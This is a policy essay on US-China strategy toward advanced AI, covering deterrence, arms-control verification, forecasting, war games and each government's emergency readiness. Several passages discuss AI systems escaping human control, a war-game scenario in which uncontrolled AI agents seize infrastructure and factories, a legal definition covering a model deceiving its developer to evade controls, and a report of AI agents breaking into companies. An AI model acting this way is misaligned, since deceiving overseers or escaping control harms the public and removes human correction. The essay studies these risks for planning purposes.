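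*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, makes the most ambitious argument for resilience. In the long run, countries compete on the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gains 80 from AI and loses 10 does better than one that gains 100 and loses 40, even if its AI is less advanced. The paper concludes that a country that loses the early race could therefore pull ahead later.

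Resilience is expensive, and a country has to pay for it in advance. An attacker can also target the weakest point, so burying ten data centres achieves little if they all depend on one unprotected substation. Mueller expects private companies to resist measures that make them less efficient unless the government can convince them the measures are necessary.

The main objection to resilience is that it does little to make AI itself safer. A country might recover from a cyberattack or an engineered disease, but it could not count on recovering from a superintelligence that had escaped human control. Some protections could make that danger worse, since keeping copies of an AI system at many sites would make it harder to switch off.

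### Promising not to attack

Michael Mazarr, who helped write RAND's criticism of MAIM, proposes a nearly opposite strategy in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind and, above all, make the whole country more resilient.

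Mazarr's case depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different times in different fields. Scientists will still have to test discoveries and factories to build things, so no country will suddenly be able to impose its will on the rest. The more likely dangers are separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system causing harm by itself. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent these.

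The evidence so far mostly fits this forecast, since test scores have risen steadily and recent models' skills are uneven. Automated research could still produce a sudden jump, and Mazarr accepts that leaders might then be tempted to attack.

Even if AI progress were gradual, each government would judge for itself what counted as falling decisively behind. If both wanted a margin of safety, they could end up racing while keeping their promises not to attack.

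### Why a promise is hard to believe

Mazarr's pledge covers attacks made before superintelligence exists, but a rival may worry more about what happens afterwards. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest examine how the United States could convince other states that it would not "trample" them, meaning use an overwhelming advantage to destroy their sovereignty.

They identify two main difficulties. One is the familiar commitment problem, which is worse here because a dominant United States might no longer need other countries' cooperation. The other is that intentions change. A sincere president leaves office after a few years, and even one who stays might find dominance more tempting once it is within reach.

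Patell and Guest adapt a standard game of signalling to show what a promise would have to do:

1. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only Washington knows which. It sends a signal of restraint that carries some cost.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack.
3. If the rival holds back, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

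Suppose that an aggressive government values dominance at 100, a restrained one values it at 0, and either would lose 50 in a preventive war. If the signal is a payment made in advance, a restrained government would pay up to 50 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 150, because it would also gain dominance. The rival therefore can't tell from the payment which government it faces.

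A penalty for breaking the promise can work better. If an aggressive government gains 100 by breaking its word, a penalty of 40 still leaves it 60 better off, but a penalty of 120 leaves it 20 worse off, so it keeps the promise. The rival can then rely on the promise without knowing whether the government is restrained or aggressive.

Patell and Guest use this reasoning to compare four kinds of costly signal:

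| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example | Effect on an aggressive government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending on research into AI that follows rules | None |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Funding that research for years | None |
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Restrains it if the penalty exceeds the value of dominance |
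| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | A deposit held by another country | Restrains it if the deposit is large enough |

Breaking a public pledge is unlikely to bring a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing, especially if the United States gained from breaking it.

A deposit doesn't depend on voters or reputation. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But a government with superintelligence might be able to take them back by force, or might be rich enough to afford losing them.

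A more radical approach is to remove the option of attacking. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers could build AI that lacks the skills needed to trample other states, or that refuses to use them. This runs into several problems:

- Nobody can yet make AI refuse such requests reliably.
- Rivals would have to confirm the limits of every known system and also confirm that no secret systems exist.
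- An AI system that does ordinary science might still invent something with military uses.
- A limited system might help to design a successor without the limits.

The limits could also apply to weapons. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its owner would have a reason to fake an attack so that it could fire, and an enemy would have a reason to hide a real one. It would be easier to build a missile that doesn't work inside a certain country's borders, since it would only need to detect its own location. Patell and Guest also suggest an automatic penalty, such as cutting power to military data centres if the United States strikes first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a partial precedent for this. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

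Some weaker measures are available now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. A president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could tighten the law on covert action, whose exceptions might let a president keep most members of the intelligence committees uninformed indefinitely. Congress would have to word any change carefully. For example, a 2014 bill on consulting Congress before a war covered only operations lasting, or expected to last, more than a week, so it might not have covered a fast strike with AI weapons.

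These measures would do little to reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to trample it, but few rivals will be certain. Suppose Beijing believes a preventive war would keep it from being trampled, and rates the harm from the war at 20 and the harm from being trampled at 100. It gains by attacking only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that it would otherwise be trampled.

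| Beijing's estimate of the chance that | Before reassurance | After reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive advantage is possible | 60% | 60% |
| The United States will gain it | 70% | 70% |
| The United States will use it to trample China | 60% | 40% |
| All three | 25% | 17% |

In this invented example, modest reassurance is enough to prevent an attack, even though Beijing still sees a 40% chance that the United States would abuse its power.

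Showing restraint also carries risks. New rules for AI-designed weapons might lead others to believe that such weapons were nearly ready. A rival whose fears had won it concessions might also demand more, including some unrelated to its survival.

### Agreeing on a limit

The US and China could make a binding agreement to ban work on superintelligence, cap the computing power used to train a model, or require companies to wait before using new models for AI research. The argument for a moratorium is that it could serve each country's interest if both took the danger seriously enough. It would also reduce the pressure to skip safety tests, because a company that skipped them would gain a smaller lead over competitors facing the same limit.

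In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where such agreements are difficult because civilian and military uses look alike and are closely mixed. To check a data centre thoroughly, an inspector might have to see the company's algorithms and training data, which could reveal industrial secrets and military weaknesses.

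They propose a narrower arrangement, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by giving it distinct hardware or safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to markets. This could work for drones, but it seems less promising for superintelligence, because one general system could do both civilian research and war planning on the same chips.

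A limit on large-scale training may be easier to check, and the checks would not have to be perfect. Suppose a banned system would take three months to build with all of a country's AI chips, but the government can hide only 5% of them. The secret project would then take 60 months. If foreign intelligence had a 5% chance of finding it each month, the chance of finding it before it was finished would be about 95%.

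However, if better training methods cut the computing power needed by 90%, the project would take only six months, and the chance of finding it would fall to 26%. An agreement that counted chips but ignored research would therefore weaken each year. Research into training methods is harder to detect than a data centre.

Some tools for checking are under development. Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to confirm the location of chips, as well as AI systems that could help inspect data centres. Patell and Guest report that hardware able to enforce limits on AI might take several more years to develop.

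Finding a violation is only useful if someone acts on it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary states would accept a halt without a reliable way to detect and stop cheating. They see MAIM as a route to an agreement to halt, enforced by the threat of sabotage. Governments could try milder penalties first, such as cutting off a violator's supply of chips.

### Which strategies conflict

MAIM works only if data centres remain vulnerable, while racing and Rideout both call for protecting them. Delaney points out that a government that preferred MAIM would avoid the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could monitor and disrupt its projects. Weak security would also let rivals steal that government's models, which conflicts with *Superintelligence Strategy*'s aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

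A government can't credibly promise never to attack its rival's AI while preparing to sabotage it, and it will struggle to reassure that rival while openly seeking dominance. Mueller notes that when a state's words and actions conflict, other states usually believe the actions.

Many other measures are compatible with more than one strategy. Most of the protections in Rideout add little to a country's ability to attack, so they fit well with Mazarr's restraint, which already depends on resilience. Being able to identify the source of an attack helps under almost any strategy. Delaney also recommends research on verification and alignment whether a government prefers MAIM or racing, because this research would make an agreement easier to enforce and shorten any pause the agreement required.

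Governments that agree on the facts may still choose different strategies. Delaney shows that the choice between MAIM and an American race depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help solve alignment, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States. Analysts can help estimate the probabilities, but political leaders have to decide how much each outcome matters.

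### How the choice depends on the facts

If AI gains are gradual, Rideout and mutual restraint look best. MAIM has no clear moment to act, and a small lead is worth less because rivals have time to respond. If gains are likely to be abrupt, promises become harder to believe and an agreed limit becomes more valuable, but governments would have to negotiate the limit and test inspections before those gains occur. A government that waits for proof that AI is accelerating will probably be too late, so governments should fund verification research even if they expect gradual progress.

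If China is not racing to superintelligence, the United States gains less from racing and could provoke the race it fears. An American threat of sabotage would have little to deter, while American projects would be the obvious targets for Chinese sabotage. Washington would give up relatively little by reassuring China, because it could keep a moderate lead without seeking dominance. If China does have a secret programme, better intelligence would be more useful than a public threat, because the United States would have to find the programme before it could sabotage it.

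If the US and China could reliably verify an agreed limit on AI, it would be the strongest option. Verification would also narrow the dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), whose supporters already hope to replace sabotage with inspections. Without verification, a limit would reward whichever side cheated, so both governments would have to rely more on resilience and on restraint that a rival can see, such as keeping chips abroad.

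A government that is unsure about all three should start with measures it can easily change. It can strengthen its AI industry, improve its ability to trace attacks, pay for research on verification and alignment, and talk to its rival. It should be much slower to announce a policy of sabotage or a goal of dominance, because a rival may still believe the announcement long after the government has dropped the policy or goal. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military. These measures would not make careless companies more careful, so Washington would still need safety rules for US developers.

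## How to plan and rehearse for capabilities that do not exist yet

Starting with measures that are easy to change helps only if a government notices when to change them. Recent history is discouraging. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions across the Arab world drew the United States back in. Joe Biden wanted calm relations with Moscow so he could concentrate on China, but then Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but they mostly had not planned for the hardest forms those forces could take.

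Three failures picked with hindsight can't show how often planning fails. A fair count would include dangers that officials prepared for but that never came. The Ukraine case is also mixed, because Washington warned of the invasion for weeks beforehand and had already agreed on many sanctions with its allies.

Chorev and Predd advise leaders to debate AI strategies with humility and to be ready to change their plans for events that could arrive this decade. That advice is milder than their essay's title, and taking the title literally would also be a mistake. A government will protect its power grid if it assumes the worst about a new capability, but it may deepen the security dilemma by assuming the worst about its rival's intentions.

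Experienced national security planners admit they are unsure how to prepare for AI. For OpenAI's February 2026 paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures including H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, and Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy. None expressed confidence that they could predict how AI would affect international security, or that anyone knew the best course of action. One thought officials had enough facts but did not believe them at a gut level: "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." The acknowledgements list only 18 interviewees, nearly all American, and OpenAI benefits from the paper's conclusion that governments need more help from AI companies. Still, many of the interviewees once ran such planning and had little reason to understate how well it could be done.

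### Why certainty would come too late

America's planned Columbia-class missile submarines are meant to serve until about 2080, so their designers had to guess how good undersea sensing would be by then. Pruet and colleagues give an example in which AI makes sensing research ten times faster from 2030. Sensing would then reach by 2040 the level previously expected in 2130, fifty years after the latest date the designers had to plan for.

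The design would be out of date well before 2040. If research goes *k* times faster from 2030, it reaches the level once expected for 2080 in the year

2030 + 50 / *k*

| Speed of research from 2030 | Year when sensing reaches the level expected for 2080 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2080 |
| 2 times faster | 2055 |
| 3.6 times faster | 2044 |
| 10 times faster | 2035 |

The third row shows the overall speedup when AI does four-fifths of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at the old speed. Even if the pace of progress only doubled, it would overtake the design halfway through the submarines' service. A rival would still have to build and deploy the sensors, which would give the US Navy some time to respond.

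Nobody knows the right value of *k*. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, again a factor of ten. They also quote Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI might slow science down by helping researchers get good predictions out of wrong theories.

Governments' own lead times are easier to measure.

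| Response | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a weapon | Columbia-class submarines, from early design to the first planned patrol | About 20 years |
| Replacing a technical standard | Encryption that resists quantum computers, from the discovery of the threat (1994) to the first American standards (2024) | 30 years |
| Passing a law | Subsidies for American chip factories, from the first bill (June 2020) to the funding (August 2022) | 26 months |
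| Agreeing a treaty | New START, a US-Russian nuclear treaty, from the decision to negotiate (April 2009) to entry into force (February 2011) | 22 months |

New START was quick because the two governments had forty years of practice and were limiting weapons they could count. A first treaty on AI would have neither advantage. Replacing vulnerable encryption took so long partly because the threat seemed distant. The American standards agency did not announce a competition to find replacements until 2015, 21 years after the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could break common codes. Pruet and colleagues add that organisations would have needed many years to switch even if the new codes had been ready at once.

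They therefore think the argument over dates matters less than it seems. Much of it is now about whether far more capable AI is two or ten years away, and both are short compared with the time institutions take to change. They also warn of a "false stability", in which so much is uncertain that every expensive precaution looks premature, nothing visibly changes, and officials mistake the delay for safety.

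### Which way forecasts tend to err

Planners still need dates to work with, and recent forecasts have mostly predicted AI progress later than it arrived. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who had taken a company leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well.

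Some of the errors were large:

- Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI agents would complete tasks of three hours with an 80% success rate. Agents reached that level in April.
- Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was 94% by September 2026.
- In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026.

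The three-hour mark means task length grew twelvefold in the 14 months after February 2025. At that pace, it would grow about fiftyfold in the time it took to conclude New START.

Todd gives two reasons for the mistakes in his forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous few months would last, so he often settled on a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can be as large an improvement as one from 10% to 20%, even though it looks trivial.

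Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the 2025 score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. An error about hacking should worry a security planner more than one about mathematics. Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output were right.

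So it makes sense to expect new capabilities sooner than the consensus does, especially in hacking, without assuming that they will transform the economy as quickly. Planners should also allow for more error in both directions. When the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% sure of, the ranges were so narrow and so different that, on one question about programming contests, no result could have fallen within more than half of them.

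### A planning procedure

A plan that can survive errors of this size needs four things:

1. several very different futures, so that it doesn't depend on one forecast;
2. actions that would be worth taking in all of them;
3. signposts that show which future is arriving, each with a date for checking it and a person responsible;
4. decisions prepared in advance for when a signpost appears.

For the first step, a government can use existing scenarios. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight futures that differ in how centralised AGI development is and whether the outcome is good or bad for the United States. In one, "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens American rivals, above all China (RAND, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, 2025). CFG's *The future of AI* offers five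 scenarios, from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. It suggests testing policies against all five.

No set of scenarios will be complete. Pruet and colleagues note that quantum code-breaking, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and generative AI all came as surprises. The scenarios are more useful for finding weak plans than for predicting what will happen. This table shows how three measures would perform in four futures.

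| Measure | AI progress stalls | The US keeps a clear lead | China draws level | An AI system escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual backups for power and water | Helps against ordinary hackers | Helps if a rival tries sabotage | Helps if a rival tries sabotage | May be essential |
| A team that can check a claim about AI within days | Exposes exaggeration | Shows how large the lead is | Prevents panic over false claims | Helps identify the system |
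| A crash programme to build AGI | Wastes the money | Extends the lead but alarms Beijing | Could regain the lead or provoke an attack | Could make the escape more likely |

The first two are worth starting now. The crash programme depends on one forecast being right, and a government that wants it should at least state that forecast.

Planning only for disasters can leave a government with no idea of what it wants. Backcasting starts from a hoped-for outcome and works backwards. RAND (2025) describes a workshop in June 2024 that combined this method with lessons from history. For example, if the goal were for the US and China to be able to confirm by 2032 that neither was building superintelligence, inspectors might need to run a full trial by 2030, and engineers might need a working way to track chips by 2028. The two governments would then have to agree on a small pilot in 2027, so the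 first deadline would be only months away.

### Signposts that leave enough time

Many scenario exercises produce signposts, but few check whether those signposts would appear early enough. The Atlantic Council's *Alternate Cybersecurity Futures* (2019) recommends choosing "waypoints" that confirm or refute the assumptions behind each future. A useful waypoint also has to appear long enough before the harm for the response to be completed.

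Suppose that in December 2026, forecasters expect that AI will be able to shut down a regional power grid in December 2030. The government would need six months to approve and fund backup controls, and utilities would then need 30 months to install them. If the forecast is right, the government has to start by December 2027. But if the capability arrives in half the expected time, in December 2028, the government should have started in December 2025. It has to begin now or shorten the 36 months, perhaps by buying the slowest components in advance, because watching more closely can't make up for the late start.

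Early signposts often appear outside the military. Superconducting sensors can detect the small magnetic disturbance caused by a submarine's hull, but they are hard to use at sea because they must be kept very cold. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. If they found one, a navy that followed this research might have years of warning before anyone built a network of these sensors, while a navy that waited for reports of a detected submarine would have almost none.

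The next table gives some possible signposts, including one for the suspicion that Beijing has begun a secret programme.

| Signpost | When to check | Who is responsible | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI test scores stay well above the trend line for six months | Every quarter | Head of AI testing | Planners bring forward every date that depends on AI |
| An AI agent takes over a company network despite active defenders | At each major release | Head of cyber defence | Utilities start installing manual backups |
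| Beijing stops open releases or pools companies' chips | Every month | A named intelligence official | The government reconsiders whether China is racing |
| A practical superconductor works at much higher temperatures | Every year | The navy's chief scientist | Work begins on decoys and new patrol routes |

To guard against false stability, a named person should state in writing, on a fixed date, whether the signpost has appeared. Planners should also set the threshold in advance, or officials who dislike the consequences will be tempted to explain the evidence away.

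Some important changes may leave no visible sign. A small data centre could produce a military discovery without any test site or large factory, and companies keep their strongest models private for months. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, and how long it would need to turn its civilian computing power to a national purpose. A country with many chips could still be slow to use them in an emergency.

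### Decisions prepared in advance

Predd and colleagues at RAND expect US policy on AGI to develop more through crises than through laws passed beforehand, so they recommend preparing contingency plans, or "playbooks". A playbook for a large cyberattack might include draft legal orders, phone numbers for the companies that run the affected systems, and a message for Beijing that officials and translators have already checked.

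*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) provides questions for preparing such decisions. They cover private companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, trade, the armed forces and intelligence. Answering them beforehand should reveal conflicts that would be hard to resolve in a crisis. For example, the treasury might plan to sanction a Chinese company on the same day that the cyber agency needs help from that company's engineers.

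Playbooks are a poor substitute for some kinds of prevention. If an AI system has already spread across the world's networks, even an excellent plan may come too late, so developers need safety rules before the first crisis. A playbook can also go unread. American officials wrote one for epidemics in 2016, but the government made little use of it when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. Rehearsals at least ensure that the people who need a plan have read it.

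### What happened when people rehearsed

RAND's "Day After" exercises are the largest published effort of this kind, and their format predates modern AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, from the 1990s, used it to take officials and industry executives through an imaginary cyber crisis, and earlier versions dealt with nuclear proliferation. The AI version lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, usually as members of the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security. In the second half the crisis changes, generally for the worse, while a notetaker records what the players want to know and what they wish they had. Rich Girven, who describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", says RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by the time the first report appeared in October 2025.

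The Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, most directly combines the rivalry with rapid AI progress. Players first learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claims that it has already built AGI and asks for government support.

Predd and colleagues report that the players had to judge technical claims they could not check. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The players also wanted a quick way to assess whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. An answer would show how much of their disagreement was about facts, though it would not settle it.

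In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur abroad. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and have begun taking over factories. The scenario may have sounded far-fetched when RAND first ran it in spring 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into two companies.

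In all four runs, players first asked who was responsible for the attack, because the best response depended on the answer. If it was China, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was AI agents, the United States needed China's help immediately to lock down networks, and mobilising against China would probably destroy any chance of getting it. Fear of further attacks also pushed players towards more aggressive action.

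This is a clear way for US-China rivalry and rapid AI progress to make each other worse. An AI accident would be easier to contain if the two countries trusted each other, and the rivalry makes officials likely to mistake it for an attack. RAND didn't run the same accident scenario with friendlier relations, so it did not test how much the rivalry mattered.

The players did identify steps that would help regardless of who was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They then found that they did not know which systems the government could shut down, how to reach the companies that ran them, or what the shutdowns would do to the economy. A government could collect all of this information before a crisis. Some players thought the shutdown switches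 would have to be physical, since the attackers might control the software.

RAND has also rehearsed a scenario in which a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ten runs with 119 participants, players ranked better disease surveillance and early warning as the greatest need. People who have just rehearsed a pandemic will naturally favor disease surveillance, so the ranking is weak evidence about which AI danger deserves the most money. The need for fast technical analysis is a stronger result, because it came up in exercises about quite different crises.

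Other games allow more than one side to play. In Intelligence Rising, which academics have developed since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives and use cards and dice to develop AI. The facilitators of 43 games found that technology companies generally raced each other and that cooperation was difficult. Espionage and cyberattacks were widespread. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so no single team dominated.

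Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) goes too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, because the designers built the game to explore a race. The frequent ties are more interesting because they cast some doubt on the idea that a small lead must be decisive. But the number of ties also depends on how quickly the rules let a follower catch up, and the findings rely partly on what facilitators noticed and remembered.

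The AI Futures Project's exercises have a related problem. The group's *AI 2027* is a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence, with one ending in which the United States slows down and another in which it keeps racing. The story drew partly on war games, and the group has since run tabletop exercises based on it, in which someone also plays the AI systems. If players in those exercises race, their choices aren't independent evidence for the story, because the starting point and some of the story's assumptions came from earlier games. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, citing the group's own estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. That estimate is evidence about the pace of AI, but it is little evidence of whether governments would behave as the story describes.

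### How far to trust an exercise

Exercises are good at finding missing information, missing powers and conflicting plans. A single run can show that nobody knows who is allowed to shut down a data centre, and officials can check that the next morning. Exercises are much worse at estimating how likely something is. Even if all four Robot Insurgency groups had made the same choice, the true share of such groups that would do so could be as low as 47%, because four in a row would still happen about one time in 20 at that rate. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs, so the four runs were not exact repetitions.

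The choice of players also matters. By RAND's count, only 17 of the 50 people in those runs were current or former American officials. The other 33 were analysts, and one group had nine junior analysts, two senior analysts and one government staff member. Analysts may think of more options than a cabinet would, but they have never had to answer to Congress for a mobilisation. Nobody played the Chinese government in the Robot Insurgency runs, so players could learn what American officials might ask of Beijing but not how Beijing would reply.

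A badly designed exercise can feel realistic and still teach players something false. In a simulation described in *Beyond human control* (2025), 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers acted out a US-China race to AGI. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Losing access to chips could have that effect, but it could also lead Beijing to invest in factories and wait. If the moderator had chosen that outcome, the players might have concluded that export bans keep the peace. Organisers can reduce this problem by writing down the reasons for each ruling, or by asking two experts to rule separately and telling the players when the experts disagree.

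Sponsors sometimes interfere more directly. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, a retired general playing the enemy used motorcycle messengers and small boats to sink 16 American warships in the simulation. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what the enemy could do, and the American side won. The exercise had exposed a serious weakness, but the official victory made it easier to ignore, so organisers who want to learn from an exercise should let a loss by their own side stand.

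Better exercises could measure how much the rivalry adds to an AI crisis. RAND could randomly give half of the groups in Robot Insurgency a briefing that describes calm relations with China and the other half one that describes a blockade of Taiwan. If 20% of groups would mobilise against China in calm times and 60% during a blockade, about 22 groups in each half would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Those 44 runs are fewer than the 52 RAND had completed by October 2025, but one question would take up nearly all of a series that size. Language models can play thousands of games for far less money, but the results would describe the models' behaviour rather than officials'.

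Whoever runs an exercise should give each finding an owner and a deadline, as with a signpost. Between January and August 2019, the US health department rehearsed the arrival of a deadly respiratory virus from China in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. It exposed shortages of medical supplies and confusion over which agency was in charge. A draft report was ready that October, but the government had fixed few of these problems when Covid-19 reached the United States three months later.

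## How to check what Washington and Beijing have ready

An exercise takes weeks to arrange. An official can find many of the same gaps in an afternoon by asking what would happen if an alarming AI capability appeared tomorrow. Five questions cover most of it:

1. Who would learn of it first?
2. Who would judge whether it was real and how dangerous it was?
3. Who may decide what to do?
4. What could they do within days?
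5. Who would call the other government?

A good answer names an office, the legal power it would use and the last time it used that power. The answer is more reliable if it rests on a law in force, because the law binds whoever holds office next year. People who make a voluntary commitment can drop it whenever they want, and a remark in a television interview doesn't commit anyone to anything.

### Washington's answers

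This table shows where the main American measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers report certain incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Large developers report within 72 hours |
| CAISI, the government's model-testing body | Operating, under voluntary agreements | Tests a suspect model |
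| Pentagon committee on advanced AI | Required by law, with a report due on January 31, 2027 | Advises on AGI in advance |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed on September 29, 2026 | Commits companies to internal controls |
| Super Intelligence Force | Announced on October 4, 2026 | Coordinates federal agencies |

AI companies would almost certainly learn first, because they test their models before releasing them. State law mostly determines what they must then report. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

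The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, death or injury resulting from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If a model found a way to disable air-defence radars during an ordinary test and then did as its developer asked, none of these categories would clearly apply. The finding might appear only in the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send to the state, normally every three months. Those summaries also go to Sacramento, but officials in Washington would make any decision about China.

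President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to share safety-test results with the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then, the government has relied mainly on companies to volunteer early warnings.

CAISI has the clearest mandate to judge what they report. In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave the center its present name and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. The department also asked it to seek voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. Its joint tests of Kimi K3 showed that it can work quickly, but K3 was already publicly available. To test a secret model, CAISI needs the developer's cooperation. For classified matters, the government also has the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

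In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must examine technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what rivals including China are doing, and propose how the armed forces should adopt and oversee such systems. Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027. As a planning body, the committee could prepare options for officials to use in a crisis, but it was not designed to manage the crisis itself.

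The Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, comes closer to a crisis team. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. A task force can bring agencies together quickly, but it has only the legal powers its members already hold. The NSA can issue binding orders to operators of the most sensitive government networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems. Neither can give comparable orders to a private laboratory or power company, so much of the response would depend on requests. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise ran into this problem when trying to work out which systems the government could shut down.

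The White House Accord is meant to make the companies themselves better prepared. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could usefully discover that a company has no procedure for warning the government. But the Accord is voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline might anger the president but would not be fined.

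### Beijing's answers

China's national emergency response plan, which the Communist Party and the State Council revised in February 2025, mentions AI safety alongside dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should build systems to monitor AI, warn of its risks and respond to emergencies. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, requires the state to strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. These texts establish that handling AI emergencies is the government's responsibility, but they are too general to show who would do what on the first day of one.

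The rules on cyber incidents are much more specific. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. A separate rule from 2021 gives companies two days to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry. It also bars people who find an undisclosed flaw from passing it to foreigners other than the product's maker. These rules would require a fast report if an AI system attacked a Chinese power company, but might not if one discovered a new kind of attack in a laboratory, since there would be no incident and perhaps no faulty product.

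China has no single testing body with a public record like CAISI's. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of universities and state-backed laboratories that represents the country in international AI safety discussions. Members such as Shanghai AI Laboratory test models. Regulators also require companies to assess many public chatbots before launch, although much of this assessment concerns political content. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses the loss of human control over AI but is guidance rather than law.

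Decisions would rise quickly to the Party leadership. Xi chairs both the commission that oversees cyberspace policy and the military commission that would control any armed response. The Cybersecurity Law allows the State Council to restrict network communications in a particular area during a serious public-security emergency. Beijing has used such powers before, cutting most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after riots there in July 2009.

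| Question | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns first | The company, with a duty to report some harms under state law | The company, with a duty to report cyber incidents within hours |
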